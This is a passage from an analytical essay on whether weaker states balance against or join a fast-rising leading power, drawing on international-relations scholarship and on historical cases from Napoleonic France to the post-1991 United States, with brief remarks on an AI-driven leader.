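A fast rise also makes the leader's strength harder to judge. The book argues that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions, because a government that doesn't know how strong its opponent is can't decide how large a response it needs. If the leader's strength relative to the rest grows at a continuous rate of 3 per cent a year, year-old figures understate it by 3 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, they understate it by 26 per cent.

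The weaker state may lose its protector too. MacDonald and Parent's *Graceful Decline* (2011) compares 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economic output and stayed down for at least five years. The speed of the decline explained how much the power retrenched, or cut back its commitments abroad. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, adds that faster decliners were more likely to renounce risky commitments and cut military spending. A promise to defend a small country next to the rising power would be an obvious commitment to cut.

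Early joiners may also get better terms. Fiammenghi argues that a leader in the middle stage has a reason to reward other states for not opposing it, and that the rewards should grow as the leader moves further past the security threshold. After the absolute threshold, it needs their goodwill less and the rewards start to shrink. A state that joins before then can bargain over its support, while one that waits until the outcome is obvious may have to accept whatever the leader offers. States can also join because the leader is visibly gaining momentum, as in Schweller's "wave of the future" bandwagoning.

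But a very fast leader may not pay much. Subsidies use up resources it could spend on growth, and Fiammenghi notes that it might rationally head straight for the absolute threshold, accepting more danger on the way. Followers may also see that the payments will end. Fiammenghi draws on work by the economist Luca Lambertini to treat the relationship as a repeated game, in which players cooperate only if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely. A rapid rise brings the end of the game closer, so joining early is attractive mainly when the reward is immediate or hard to take back.

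### Why speed might favour resisting early

A state that expects the leader to dominate it soon may prefer to resist while it still can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why the leader may be unable to prevent this by promising generous treatment later. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, he argues, the leader is certain to want to break that promise once it is stronger. Its opponents foresee this, so they resist before they become weaker.

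An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Suppose the leader and its opponents are dividing a benefit worth 100 a year for two years. If the opponents fight now, they have a 70 per cent chance of winning and keeping everything in both years, which is worth 140 on average. If they wait, their chance falls to 30 per cent, and the leader will concede only about 30 next year. Even if it gives them the entire 100 this year, they end up with 130, so they fight. (War costs the same in either year, so its cost cancels out.) If their chance fell only to 50 per cent, waiting could bring them 150, and the two sides could make a deal.

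Powell's logic also applies to bargaining over things that affect future power. A weaker state that gives the leader a base or a strategic industry weakens its own position in the next negotiation, so a small demand from a fast-rising leader may be worth resisting.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) offers some statistical evidence that as a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to attack it. The paper estimates these chances and compares them with who starts wars. This evidence is about war between pairs of states, though, and most weaker states facing a leader could not start a war with any hope of success. They can instead join a coalition or refuse to help the leader.

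In the model in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015), slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* argues that a state will avoid an investment that would shift power quickly if its rivals can see it and would attack to stop it. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish before its rivals find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone.

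MacDonald and Parent's cases suggest that preventive war is uncommon. War broke out near the change in ranking in only one to four of the 18 cases, and declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than other great powers to start a dispute. Great powers in steep decline also signed more alliance agreements, averaging 3.6 new ones over five years, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. This partly offsets the danger that a weaker state will be abandoned, because a declining rival may withdraw troops but still want allies. However, the number of agreements does not show how many were aimed at the rising power or whether the new allies would have fought.

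Both arguments about speed can apply to the same leader at different times. Resistance makes sense while enough other states might still combine to stop the leader, but much less sense as the share of their strength needed to do so approaches 82 per cent. A fast rise makes resistance more urgent but leaves less time to organise it, so a weaker state that sees the danger early may still join the leader if it doubts that the others will act in time.

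### Do governments look far enough ahead?

Early resistance requires governments to act on dangers that are still some years away. David Edelstein finds in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that they often delay. Established powers frequently cooperate with rising ones, especially in the early years, because the benefits are immediate and the threat is distant and uncertain. He attributes this to leaders' time horizons, or how much weight they give the future compared with the present.

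In his account of the book for Zeringue (2017), Edelstein describes Britain in the 1920s as facing a "now-or-later" dilemma over Germany. It could take on the burden of constraining Germany at once or put it off, and it gave priority to its short-term economic problems. Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, understood that early aggression would harm Germany's long-term aims, so he reassured the other powers, and they eased the pressure of the Treaty of Versailles on his country.

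In the numerical example, a government that looks further ahead can make the opposite choice. When the opponents' chance of winning fell only from 70 to 50 per cent, a government that looked two years ahead preferred to wait. If the benefit is worth 100 a year and the opponents' chance stays at 50 per cent after the first year, a government that looks ten years ahead resists now, because fighting now is worth 700 and waiting at most 550.

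A rapid rise could make even short-sighted governments act, by bringing the danger within the period they care about. For a government that plans five years ahead, the 45 per cent threshold would be too far off to consider if the leader had a 3 per cent growth advantage, but just close enough at 10 per cent. This argument is an inference from Edelstein's theory, and his cases can't settle it. They include Bismarck's Germany, the United States as it overtook Britain, and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, none of which sustained a growth advantage close to 30 per cent.

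The theory is also hard to test. In the Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a review of the book, Albert Wolf objects that Edelstein never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a measure, a scholar can always say that a government cooperated because it was thinking about the short term. Edelstein told Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that he could not say whether time horizons belong to states or to individual leaders. If they belong to individuals, an election could change a country's response even if the rising state kept growing at the same rate.

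In *Competition with China and the Future of the Asian International Order*, Edelstein (2019) expects some smaller Asian states to balance against China and others to profit from cooperating with it despite the long-term threat. He attributes the earlier cooperation between Washington and Beijing to Chinese patience and American concern with more immediate threats, and its breakdown partly to China's growing assertiveness. A patient leader has to keep reassuring others for as long as they could still stop it. With a 3 per cent growth advantage that would be about 16 years, long enough for several changes of government, but with a 30 per cent advantage it would be less than two.

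## How often have states balanced against the leading power, and how often have they joined it?

Jack Levy and William Thompson find that over the last five centuries, Europe's great powers generally allied against any land power that came close to dominating the continent, but not against leading sea powers. Other scholars find balancing much less common, partly because they study different parts of the world and count different things.

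### Land powers and sea powers

Levy and Thompson's first study, published in 2005, covers Europe from 1495 to 1999. It compares the strongest land power with the great powers as a group, whereas Walt counted decisions by individual governments in two regions. It mainly measures the leader's share of military resources and whether other great powers allied against it.

Other states began to balance once a continental power held about a third of the total. In a later conference paper, Levy and Thompson (2007) describe states as systematically balancing against land powers that approached hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers. Being the strongest state in Europe was therefore not enough to provoke a coalition. A scholar who expects a coalition against whichever state is strongest will record many failures to balance, including some from periods when no state was close to dominating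 the continent.

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied how often coalitions formed with or against the leading sea powers of the same five centuries, and how large those coalitions were. They found almost the reverse pattern. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leader were more frequent and larger than alliances against it.

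They argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A dominant land power threatens its neighbours whatever it says today, because its army could invade them. Other states are threatened by a dominant sea power when it does something harmful, such as closing a trade route, so they may resist that act without trying to weaken the leader overall. An AI leader that sells services abroad resembles a sea power in this respect, at least until it uses those services to coerce its customers.

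Britain shows why so many states were willing to work with a sea power. As Fiammenghi points out, Britain's army was too small to win a war of conquest in Europe, and at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 it strengthened its position at sea instead of taking land on the continent. It could then change partners as needed. It restrained Russia with French help in the 1830s and France with Russian help in 1840, and later sided with both against Germany.

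Britain's partnerships also make the results harder to interpret. In an alliance with Britain against Germany, France joins the leading sea power and balances against the leading land power, so the same treaty can support both of Levy and Thompson's findings. Some of the alliances with sea powers probably had little to do with bandwagoning, because the partners were mainly worried about another state's army.

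Fiammenghi also objects that the study treats Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers in their day. He thinks it odd to expect coalitions against countries that were nowhere near hegemony. This could help explain why balancing at sea was rare overall, but not why it became rarer as the leader grew stronger. If states failed to balance because most leaders were too weak to be dangerous, they should have balanced more often against the stronger ones.

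A count of coalitions also misses internal balancing, such as a great power's decision to build more warships of its own.

The United States fits neither pattern neatly. Levy and Thompson ask why other states failed to balance against it while it was rising but not yet a hegemon. Fiammenghi answers that the Soviet Union kept a rough balance with it for decades and then collapsed. The collapse suddenly widened the American lead and left other states little choice but to acquiesce. A leader's share of power can therefore jump even when its growth is ordinary, and governments watching its growth rate may get no warning.

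The number of great powers may also matter. Motin (2024) claims in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that when there are exactly three, the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. Powell found no general tendency to balance in his game, but this doesn't directly contradict Motin, because Powell worked out what states would do under stated assumptions, while Motin's claim is about what great powers have usually done.

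### Counting states or measuring results

The historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing, however defined, is the most common response to a threat. In his 1994 article *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, he argued that states could also hide, join the stronger side, or "transcend" the conflict by trying to settle it through shared rules and institutions, as the small German states did in 1785. Many states joined Napoleon because they feared reprisals or wanted territory.

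Schroeder's objection is compatible with Levy and Thompson's results. European states often hid from the leading power or joined it, even though at least some great powers usually allied against a near-hegemon.

Fiammenghi argues that counting states is the wrong way to judge whether a leader will succeed. Analysts judge a company by its profits rather than the number of goods it sold, he says, and scholars should likewise judge balancing by its effect on the leader's security. Austria fought France almost alone in 1809. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, the Russians fought him alone, apart from the war already under way in Spain and Portugal. Most governments were not resisting in those years, yet France's security was repeatedly at risk.

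An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a leader has 35 per cent of all military capabilities, two other great powers have 27 and 25 per cent, and thirteen small states have 1 per cent each.

| Who joins the leader | States opposing the leader | Capabilities on the leader's side | Capabilities against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen small states | 2 of 15 | 48 per cent | 52 per cent |
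| Only the great power with 25 per cent | 14 of 15 | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |

Almost all states can join the leader and still leave it facing a stronger coalition, or almost all can balance against it and leave it comfortably ahead. Even the total capabilities on each side are only a guide, because a determined opponent can be more dangerous than a stronger one that would rather not fight. A small state may also be more important than its army alone would make it if it controls a strait or a base that the leader needs.

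The disagreement goes back to Waltz's *Theory of International Politics*, in which Fiammenghi finds two versions of balancing. In one, balances of power recur whatever individual governments intend. In the other, competition pushes states to behave alike, which suggests that most of them should balance. Critics such as John Vasquez tested the second version and concluded that states do not balance as regularly as Waltz assumed, though a defender can answer that Waltz meant the first.

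If balance-of-power theory predicts only that a balance will form, any leader's defeat seems to confirm it, even when the leader lost because it overextended itself and opposing coalitions contributed little. To support the theory, researchers need to show that other states' resistance produced the defeat.

Coding alliances by power alone can also misrepresent why states formed them. In *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (2004), Kevin Sweeney and Paul Fritz argue that interests explain great-power alliances. Two governments that want the same thing may sign a treaty without thinking much about which side is stronger, but a coder will still record it as balancing or bandwagoning. Schweller likewise expects a state's goals to decide which side it takes.

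### Outside modern Europe

Balancing looks much less successful outside modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) collects eight case studies of other international systems, most of them ancient. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

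The editors mainly asked whether one state came to dominate each system. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. A leader can have this control over some neighbours and not others. Even Rome, for example, did not control the Parthian Empire on its border. The editors therefore treated systems as more or less hierarchical, rather than sorting them into independent states and empires.

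The editors also examined how states behaved separately from whether power ended up balanced. Most scholars accept that power in Europe ended up roughly balanced but doubt that alliances and arms build-ups caused it. In these other systems, the result was hegemony "over and over again", so looking only at results would have refuted balance-of-power theory at once. The editors therefore asked whether states had at least tried to balance and been overwhelmed.

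Kaufman and his co-editors count a state's alliance as balancing only if the state is acting to check a potential hegemon of the whole system. They class a state that joins the hegemon against a threatening local rival as bandwagoning, as Waltz would but Walt would not. They are broader about what a state does alone, counting emulation as balancing too, in which weaker states copy the leader's technology and institutions to compete with it.

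Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why resistance might fail. Stopping a hegemon benefits every threatened state, including those that did nothing, so states are tempted to pass the buck, and the rising power can reward those that do. Governments may also be unsure which state is the real danger, and by helping to bring down the old hegemon they can clear the way for a new one.

China is the hardest case to reconcile with generalisations from Europe. The state of Qin conquered its last rivals in 221 BCE, after centuries of competition among several strong states. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, treats this as an unsolved puzzle, because the Chinese system was continental, like Europe's, and his own results would lead us to expect successful balancing in such systems.

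Outside powers may partly explain Europe's record. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's states repeatedly relied on new powers from outside, notably Russia and the United States, to restore the balance. A system that already covers the whole world has no outside powers to enter it, which is a reason for caution about applying Europe's record to a global leader.

The ancient cases probably overstate how easily a leader today could turn early victories into lasting control. In farming societies, wealth came mostly from land, so each conquest made the conqueror richer and stronger. The gains from conquest are less certain when wealth depends on skilled workers and on firms that can leave.

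Some governments may have supported the leading power because they accepted its place at the top as legitimate, without much fear and without expecting any particular reward. Ming China, for example, was suzerain over Korea and Vietnam, which ranked below it but were not part of it. In his chapter on East Asia, David Kang attributes the region's stability partly to China's power and partly to trade, but also to Chinese identity and an established hierarchy. In a record of alliances and wars, a government that accepts such an order is hard to distinguish from one that has given up on balancing.

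These findings have weakened confidence in balancing as a general rule. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thinks realists might save a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory but would probably do better with a broader account of how states compete. He recommends studying why states balance. A weak version still has good support for Europe's great powers, because it need only claim that they tend to combine against a land power near hegemony.

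### What the record reveals about weaker states

Levy and Thompson counted only great powers, as did Sweeney and Fritz, and Motin's claim about three-power systems concerns only the three great powers. None of this work shows what percentage of small or middle powers joined a leader, and we should not assume that they behave as great powers do.

Like Walt, the realists whom Kaufman and colleagues summarise expect the weakest states to hide or bandwagon. They expect states of middling strength to hedge if the threat is high and they can't balance, cooperating with the leader while encouraging others to bear the burden of resisting it. They also expect the leader's neighbours to balance more readily than faraway states, which must pay to send their forces. The European studies do not test these predictions on small states.

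In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, Carter (2022) studied weak states statistically and found that they ally with aggressive neighbours when they face an external threat, especially if they also have serious political trouble at home. This supports Larson's and David's argument that insecure rulers may look abroad for help against their enemies. Carter advises states that want to preserve the existing order to identify unstable weak states early and help them build working institutions.

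Her result is about what makes joining more likely, not how common it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2 per cent of stable weak states ally with an aggressive neighbour in a given period and 6 per cent of unstable ones do. Instability would triple the risk, but 94 per cent of the unstable states would still not have joined.

The source of the external threat also matters, because by Walt's definition a weak state that joins an aggressive neighbour out of fear of a third country is balancing. The neighbour need not be the leading power, so a small state may side with a regional aggressor because it distrusts the leader.

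Walt's regional counts are still the most direct evidence on how often weaker states balance, but they come from a period when those states had two possible protectors.

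## What did weaker states do when past powers rose quickly?

Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany each gathered followers within a few years, then attacked their strongest partners. By contrast, there was no conquest when Britain gave way to the United States between about 1895 and 1903, or when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and no great power formed a military alliance against the Americans.

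### Napoleonic France

Bavaria allied with Napoleon on 24 August 1805, two weeks before Austrian troops invaded it. It lay between France and Austria, and Austria had tried to acquire it in the 1770s and again in the 1780s. Napoleon captured an Austrian army at Ulm in October and beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in December. Bavaria received the Tyrol from Austria, and its ruler became a king. In July 1806 it joined fifteen other states in the Confederation of the Rhine, a league under Napoleon's protection. The league's larger members absorbed many of their tiny neighbours.

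Schweller argues that the middle-sized German states joined willingly because they expected to grow. In its treaty with France, Baden justified the alliance by saying that the new war threatened the independence of the German Empire's states. That reason was odd, because France was the Empire's enemy. The historian R. B. Mowat, whom Schweller cites, thought the real reason was that Baden had gained a lot of territory with French support in 1802 and 1803.

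Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, rejects this reading. He argues that most of the states that sided with France had lost to it first, and that bandwagoning would be a convincing explanation only if they had signed before they faced war. Bavaria fits his account poorly because it signed before Ulm and Austerlitz, though war was already likely. Württemberg fits better. It signed in October 1805 with French troops already on its territory, which is close to capitulation, even though its ruler, like Bavaria's, became a king.

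Russia made peace with France at Tilsit on 7 July 1807, three weeks after losing the battle of Friedland. Whiteneck calls the peace humiliating and says Tsar Alexander I accepted it to save his army and his country. Schweller emphasises the territory that Napoleon offered and the eagerness of Alexander, who promised to be Napoleon's "second against England". Napoleon also expected him to press Denmark and Sweden to join the embargo on British trade, and to send ships to help capture Gibraltar. Defeat explains why Alexander signed, but it explains less well why he stayed on Napoleon's side in 1809, when Austria fought France again and he could have tipped the balance. But his troops hardly fought in that war.

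The wider dispute is whether Europe balanced against France at all. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, claim that states balanced against the Soviet Union after 1945 but not against Napoleon, although he was just as great a threat to the international system. They model his success as a repeated game in which each victory made his threats more believable and he rewarded states that stayed out of hostile coalitions.

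Whiteneck replies that this game leaves out Britain. He ranks the possible outcomes for a continental state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with and without active British leadership of a coalition:

| The continental state's choice | France offers rewards | France threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Without British leadership: stay out | 3 | 2 |
| Without British leadership: join the coalition | 4 | 1 |
| With British leadership: stay out | 3 | 1 |
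| With British leadership: join the coalition | 2 | 4 |

In both versions, France does better by threatening, whatever the other state chooses. Without British leadership, a threatened state should therefore stay out, because it gets 2 instead of 1. With British money, ships and troops behind it, the same state should join, because it gets 4 instead of 1.

Britain paid its allies subsidies of £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million between 1803 and 1812. By Whiteneck's count, Russia was at war with France for thirteen and a half years between 1792 and 1815, Austria for thirteen, and Prussia for only eight, so Russia and Austria had not given up resisting. The rankings in the game are also assumptions, and they fit 1809 badly. Britain was subsidising Austria and had an army in Portugal that year, yet Prussia stayed neutral. British help probably mattered, but it was not enough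 while Napoleon's main army was intact.

Schweller, citing Schroeder, argues that the coalition that finally beat France would never have formed if Napoleon had left his allies and the neutrals alone. In 1808 Napoleon removed the royal family of Spain, his ally, and started a war there that he could not finish. In June 1812 he invaded Russia, and Prussia and Austria supplied troops. After he lost most of his army there, Prussia changed sides in March 1813 and Austria in August. Bavaria followed in October, eight days before the battle of Leipzig, in return for an Austrian guarantee of its sovereignty. By February 1814 the coalition's forces were twice the size of his.

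The claim is stronger for Spain than for Russia. The embargo had damaged Russian trade, and at the end of 1810 Alexander opened his ports to neutral ships and put heavy duties on French luxuries. So eighteen months before Napoleon invaded, Russia had already stopped following him on the policy he cared about most. Historians also disagree about how far the wars were his personal doing. According to City Journal's *Napoleon’s Wars*, a review of Charles Esdaile's history, Esdaile mainly blames Napoleon's aggression and egomania, but he also blames an international system in which governments treated compromise as defeat. If the system was partly to blame, a more cautious French ruler might still have quarrelled with the same partners.

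### Germany, 1936 to 1941

Hitler could offer his partners other countries' land, which cost Germany little.

| State | Agreement with Germany | What it gained or feared | How the alignment ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Axis, October 1936; entered the war in June 1940 | Support for its claims in the Mediterranean | Armistice with the Allies, September 1943 |
| Hungary | Anti-Comintern Pact, February 1939; Tripartite Pact, November 1940 | Land from Czechoslovakia and Romania | German occupation in March 1944, after it sought peace with the Allies |
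| Soviet Union | Non-aggression pact, August 1939 | Eastern Poland, the Baltic states and Bessarabia | German invasion, June 1941 |
| Romania | Tripartite Pact, November 1940 | Fear of the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria | Changed sides, August 1944 |
| Bulgaria | Tripartite Pact, March 1941 | Land from Romania, then from Yugoslavia and Greece | Changed sides, September 1944 |

The Tripartite Pact was Germany's alliance with Italy and Japan, which smaller states could join. Hungary had lost about two thirds of its territory after the First World War, so it had a strong reason to want the borders changed. After the Munich agreement of September 1938, a German-Italian court of arbitration awarded it a broad strip of Czechoslovakia. When Germany broke up the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Hitler let Hungary take the remainder of Ruthenia, at the country's eastern end. Schweller describes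 this as a deliberate attempt to win over the Hungarian government.

Romania joined Germany's side in 1940 even though it had nothing to gain from new borders. Britain and France had guaranteed its independence in April 1939, but France fell in June 1940, and within days the Soviet Union demanded Bessarabia and northern Bukovina. In August, Germany and Italy made Romania give northern Transylvania to Hungary, then guaranteed its remaining territory. In November, Romania and Hungary joined the Tripartite Pact within days of each other. Both claimed Transylvania, and each needed Germany's support against the other.

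Frendem's *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (2016) helps explain Romania's position. A state facing a potential hegemon also has to think about its neighbours. If it resists the hegemon, it uses up forces it needs against its neighbours, who can then ally with the hegemon themselves. If it joins the hegemon, it gains protection from its neighbours but is more likely to be dominated. Frendem developed the theory for great powers and tested it on European politics between 1683 and 1913, so Romania in 1940 lies outside his evidence. His reasoning still explains Romania's choice better than fear of Germany alone does.

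The Soviet Union had less reason to fear its neighbours, and it did not want the old order back. In 1940 the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, tried to persuade Stalin that Britain and the Soviet Union should restore the European balance of power. Stalin replied that this balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany. He was also buying time, so his answer may not have given his full motive.

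The speed of Germany's advance influenced Japan, which had turned towards neutrality after Germany's pact with the Soviet Union. Germany's victories in May 1940 revived pro-German feeling in Japan and left the French and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia with little protection. "Don't miss the bus" became the catchphrase, and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact that September. A slower German advance would have given Japan's leaders more time to find out whether Britain would survive.

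Robert Kaufman thinks the 1930s refute Walt. Hitler gave ample warning of his intentions, so balancing should have been easy to predict, yet the Western democracies appeased him and rearmed slowly. Kaufman argues that the democratic process delays balancing and makes it less effective. Walt answers that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before Munich, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds Walt's reply convincing, but that response came late for smaller states. By March 1939, Austria and Czechoslovakia had already lost their independence, and Hungary had joined the Anti-Comintern Pact.

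Eric Labs is closer to Walt. He ranks bandwagoning as small states' last choice, and Elman and colleagues cite his argument that even the smallest states can balance, either by fighting or by letting others do most of the work. Poland fought Germany in 1939, and Greece fought Italy in 1940. Yugoslavia's government joined the Tripartite Pact in March 1941, but army officers overthrew it two days later and Germany invaded in April. Schweller objects, as he does to Walt, that Labs's cases leave out states like Hungary and Bulgaria, which wanted land from their neighbours. Kaufman and Labs can both be largely right, because Kaufman addresses when democracies balanced and Labs addresses what threatened small states preferred.

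Hitler broke up his own coalition, as Napoleon had. In June 1941 he attacked the Soviet Union, which was sending him oil and grain, and in December he declared war on the United States. Schweller quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who described the two countries as powers "who asked only to be left alone". That is fair for the Soviet Union but less so for the United States, which had been supplying Britain on a large scale since the spring and escorting convoys across the Atlantic. Germany's smaller partners stayed until it was losing. In Schroeder's account, as Elman and colleagues summarise it, states that had bandwagoned with Germany adjusted their policies to the course of the war.

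### Britain and the rising United States, 1895 to 1903

Winston Churchill praised Britain for opposing Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Wilhelm II when it could have joined them. "We always took the harder course," he wrote. He did not list the United States, to which Britain gave way on several disputes in less than ten years, although Britain had the larger navy and the Americans had a very small army.

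The American economy was growing faster than Britain's, though. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that the United States' share of world manufacturing rose from 14.7 per cent in 1880 to 23.6 per cent in 1900, while Britain's fell from 22.9 to 18.5 per cent. American manufacturing output therefore grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the rest of the world's combined. That matches the slowest rise in the timetable for reaching Fiammenghi's thresholds, so British governments had time to adjust.

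The first retreat concerned Venezuela's border with the colony of British Guiana. In July 1895 the US secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration, and claimed that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused. In December, President Grover Cleveland proposed that an American commission should determine the border, and implied that the United States would enforce the result. Britain agreed to arbitration in 1896. The tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land in 1899, so it lost little territory by giving way, but it had conceded that the United States had a say in such disputes.

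Britain gave up more in two other disputes. A treaty of 1850 barred either Britain or the United States from controlling a canal across Central America on its own. In the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, Britain gave up this protection and let the United States build and run a canal alone. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and a British judge, Lord Alverstone, settled the border between Alaska and Canada. Alverstone sided with the Americans on the main question, and the Canadians refused to sign. As in Hitler's arrangements, a third party bore part of the loss, though Canada lost only a strip of coast and the settlement was peaceful.

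Britain had more dangerous rivals elsewhere. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, Russia was expanding in Asia, and from 1899 to 1902 Britain was fighting in South Africa. A war with the United States would have put Canada at risk and kept British warships away from Europe. Walt's theory explains Britain's concessions to the United States reasonably well, because the Americans were an ocean away and did not threaten Britain itself. Frendem's also fits, since conceding to one power freed forces for use against others. The two countries also shared a language and many political ideas, but it is difficult to tell how much these mattered, because strategy also favoured conceding.

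Britain accommodated the United States but did not bandwagon with it. By 1906 it had withdrawn its last regular garrisons from Canada. But it did not join American quarrels, and it looked for allies against its other rivals, signing an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904. The accommodation never broke down, and in 1917 the United States entered the First World War on Britain's side.

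### The United States after 1991

Many governments were already American allies when the Soviet collapse widened the American lead, so they do not count as new followers. It is more revealing to ask why Russia, China, France or India did not ally to limit American power.

William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argues that the American lead was too large for other states to balance against. The United States led in economic, military and technological strength at once, and geography made that lead safer. Its potential challengers were neighbours in Europe and Asia, so a build-up by any of them would have alarmed the others well before it endangered the United States, which was protected by two oceans. Fiammenghi calls this school "unipolar realism" because it holds that concentrating power in one state discourages aggression and keeps the system stable.

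Walt's explanation is that most states did not feel threatened. The United States was far away and did not try to annex other great powers' land, so governments in Europe and Asia usually had more to fear from their neighbours. On this view, a more aggressive American policy should produce more resistance. If Wohlforth is right, the same policy may cause anger and diplomatic trouble but not a serious coalition, because forming one would still be too difficult.

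The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a partial test of whether other states would balance against the United States. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, and Washington failed to get a second UN Security Council resolution supporting it. Turkey's refusal to help was a bigger setback. Washington had offered it about $6 billion in grants, along with loans, to let American troops enter Iraq from Turkish territory. The Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve the deal on 1 March, and the division waiting offshore had to go to Kuwait instead. Yet no anti-American alliance followed, and Germany let the United States use its bases and airspace throughout the war. The case supports Walt in that states resisted, and Wohlforth in that their resistance stopped short of an alliance.

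Two articles published in 2005 called this kind of opposition "soft balancing". Robert Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* defines it as using non-military tools to delay, frustrate and undermine American policy without directly challenging American military power. His examples include refusing access to territory, using international institutions to slow the leader down, and building economic groups that exclude it. T. V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* also includes limited arms build-ups and informal security cooperation that could become open balancing if the threat grew. In both accounts, states use soft balancing when they object to the leader's conduct but cannot risk forming a hostile alliance.

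Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same issue of *International Security* with *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*. They argued that governments had more ordinary reasons for the same actions. Russia sold weapons to China and India partly because its arms industry needed customers. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had campaigned against an Iraq war in a close election in 2002, and most Turks opposed war in a neighbouring country. If a government would have acted the same way towards a weaker country with the same policy, it was disputing the policy rather than responding to American power.

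That comparison is the right test, but it is hard to make because nobody can observe how France would have treated a weaker United States. Pape and Paul have a stronger case when states cooperate repeatedly on unrelated issues, since a single shared objection cannot explain that. If every refusal counted as soft balancing, the theory would be almost impossible to disprove. Kai He and Huiyun Feng (2008) also used the concept to examine American policy towards China, so it need not apply only to weaker states resisting a leader.

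Some states did join the American side. NATO had 16 members in 1991 and 32 by 2024, and many of the new ones had belonged to the Soviet Union or its alliance. Waltz would call this bandwagoning, but Walt would call it balancing, because most of them joined out of fear of Russia. Russia opposed the enlargement, and its military cooperation with China grew. But the two countries had no mutual defence treaty, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

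### Speed, threat, rewards and allies

The four leaders gained their advantages in very different ways, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of speed.

| Leader | Speed | Threat to the others | Rewards for joining or giving way | Allies available against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Beat Austria, Prussia and Russia between October 1805 and June 1807 | Invasion | Land and royal titles | Britain, with money but few troops on land until 1808 |
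| Germany | Conquered most of western Europe between April and June 1940 | Invasion, and attack by hostile neighbours | Land from other states | France until June 1940, then mainly Britain |
| United States to 1903 | Grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the rest | Possible loss of Canada | Freedom to move forces elsewhere | None likely to fight the United States |
| United States after 1991 | Gained a wide lead when its rival collapsed | Low for most states | Protection and trade | No other superpower |

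France and Germany rose fast by winning battles, so their neighbours faced a rapid rise and a serious threat at the same time. The Americans rose slowly before 1903, and their lead after 1991 came from a rival's collapse. None of the four cases involved very fast growth through technology alone, which is the kind of rise an AI leader might have. They therefore can't show whether a rapid rise would attract followers without military victories or the fear of invasion.

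The level of threat also does not neatly separate the leaders that weaker states joined from those they resisted. The most threatening leaders, Napoleon and Hitler, attracted many followers, including states that feared someone else more. They could offer attractive rewards because they could take land from a third country and hand it over at once. Washington, by contrast, offered Turkey money in 2003, and Turkey's democratic parliament turned it down when the public opposed the Iraq war.

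The prospect of effective help comes closest to explaining when states changed course. Romania joined Germany after losing its French protector, and Prussia turned on Napoleon once Russia had survived his invasion and could fight beside Prussia. Britain had been ready to pay for a coalition throughout, but governments also had to believe that their ally's side could win.

This also qualifies the finding that leaders drive away their own followers. Napoleon made powerful enemies by attacking Spain and Russia, and Hitler did the same by attacking the Soviet Union, but their smaller followers did not leave in protest. Bavaria sent troops to fight Russia, and Romania sent whole armies to fight the Soviet Union. They left when the leader was losing, and it might not have been losing if it had not attacked its larger partners. The United States did not attack Britain before 1903 or its own allies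 after 1991, and none of them turned against it. Two conquerors are too few to show that such mistakes are typical, and a leader who sets out to conquer a continent may be unusually likely to make them.

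## Does economic dependence turn weaker states into followers?

In 1938 Bulgaria sold 59 per cent of its exports to Germany and bought 52 per cent of its imports there, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of Germany's trade. The economist Albert Hirschman used these figures in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The relationship is a textbook case of asymmetric dependence, in which one side would lose far more than the other if the relationship ended. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance in 1941.

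Trade may not explain why Bulgaria sided with Germany, because Germany had also offered it land. Germany was also Greece's largest customer, yet Greece fought both Italy and Germany. More recent cases, most involving China, suggest that dependence often makes governments more accommodating on particular issues but much less often turns them into allies.

### How trade becomes power

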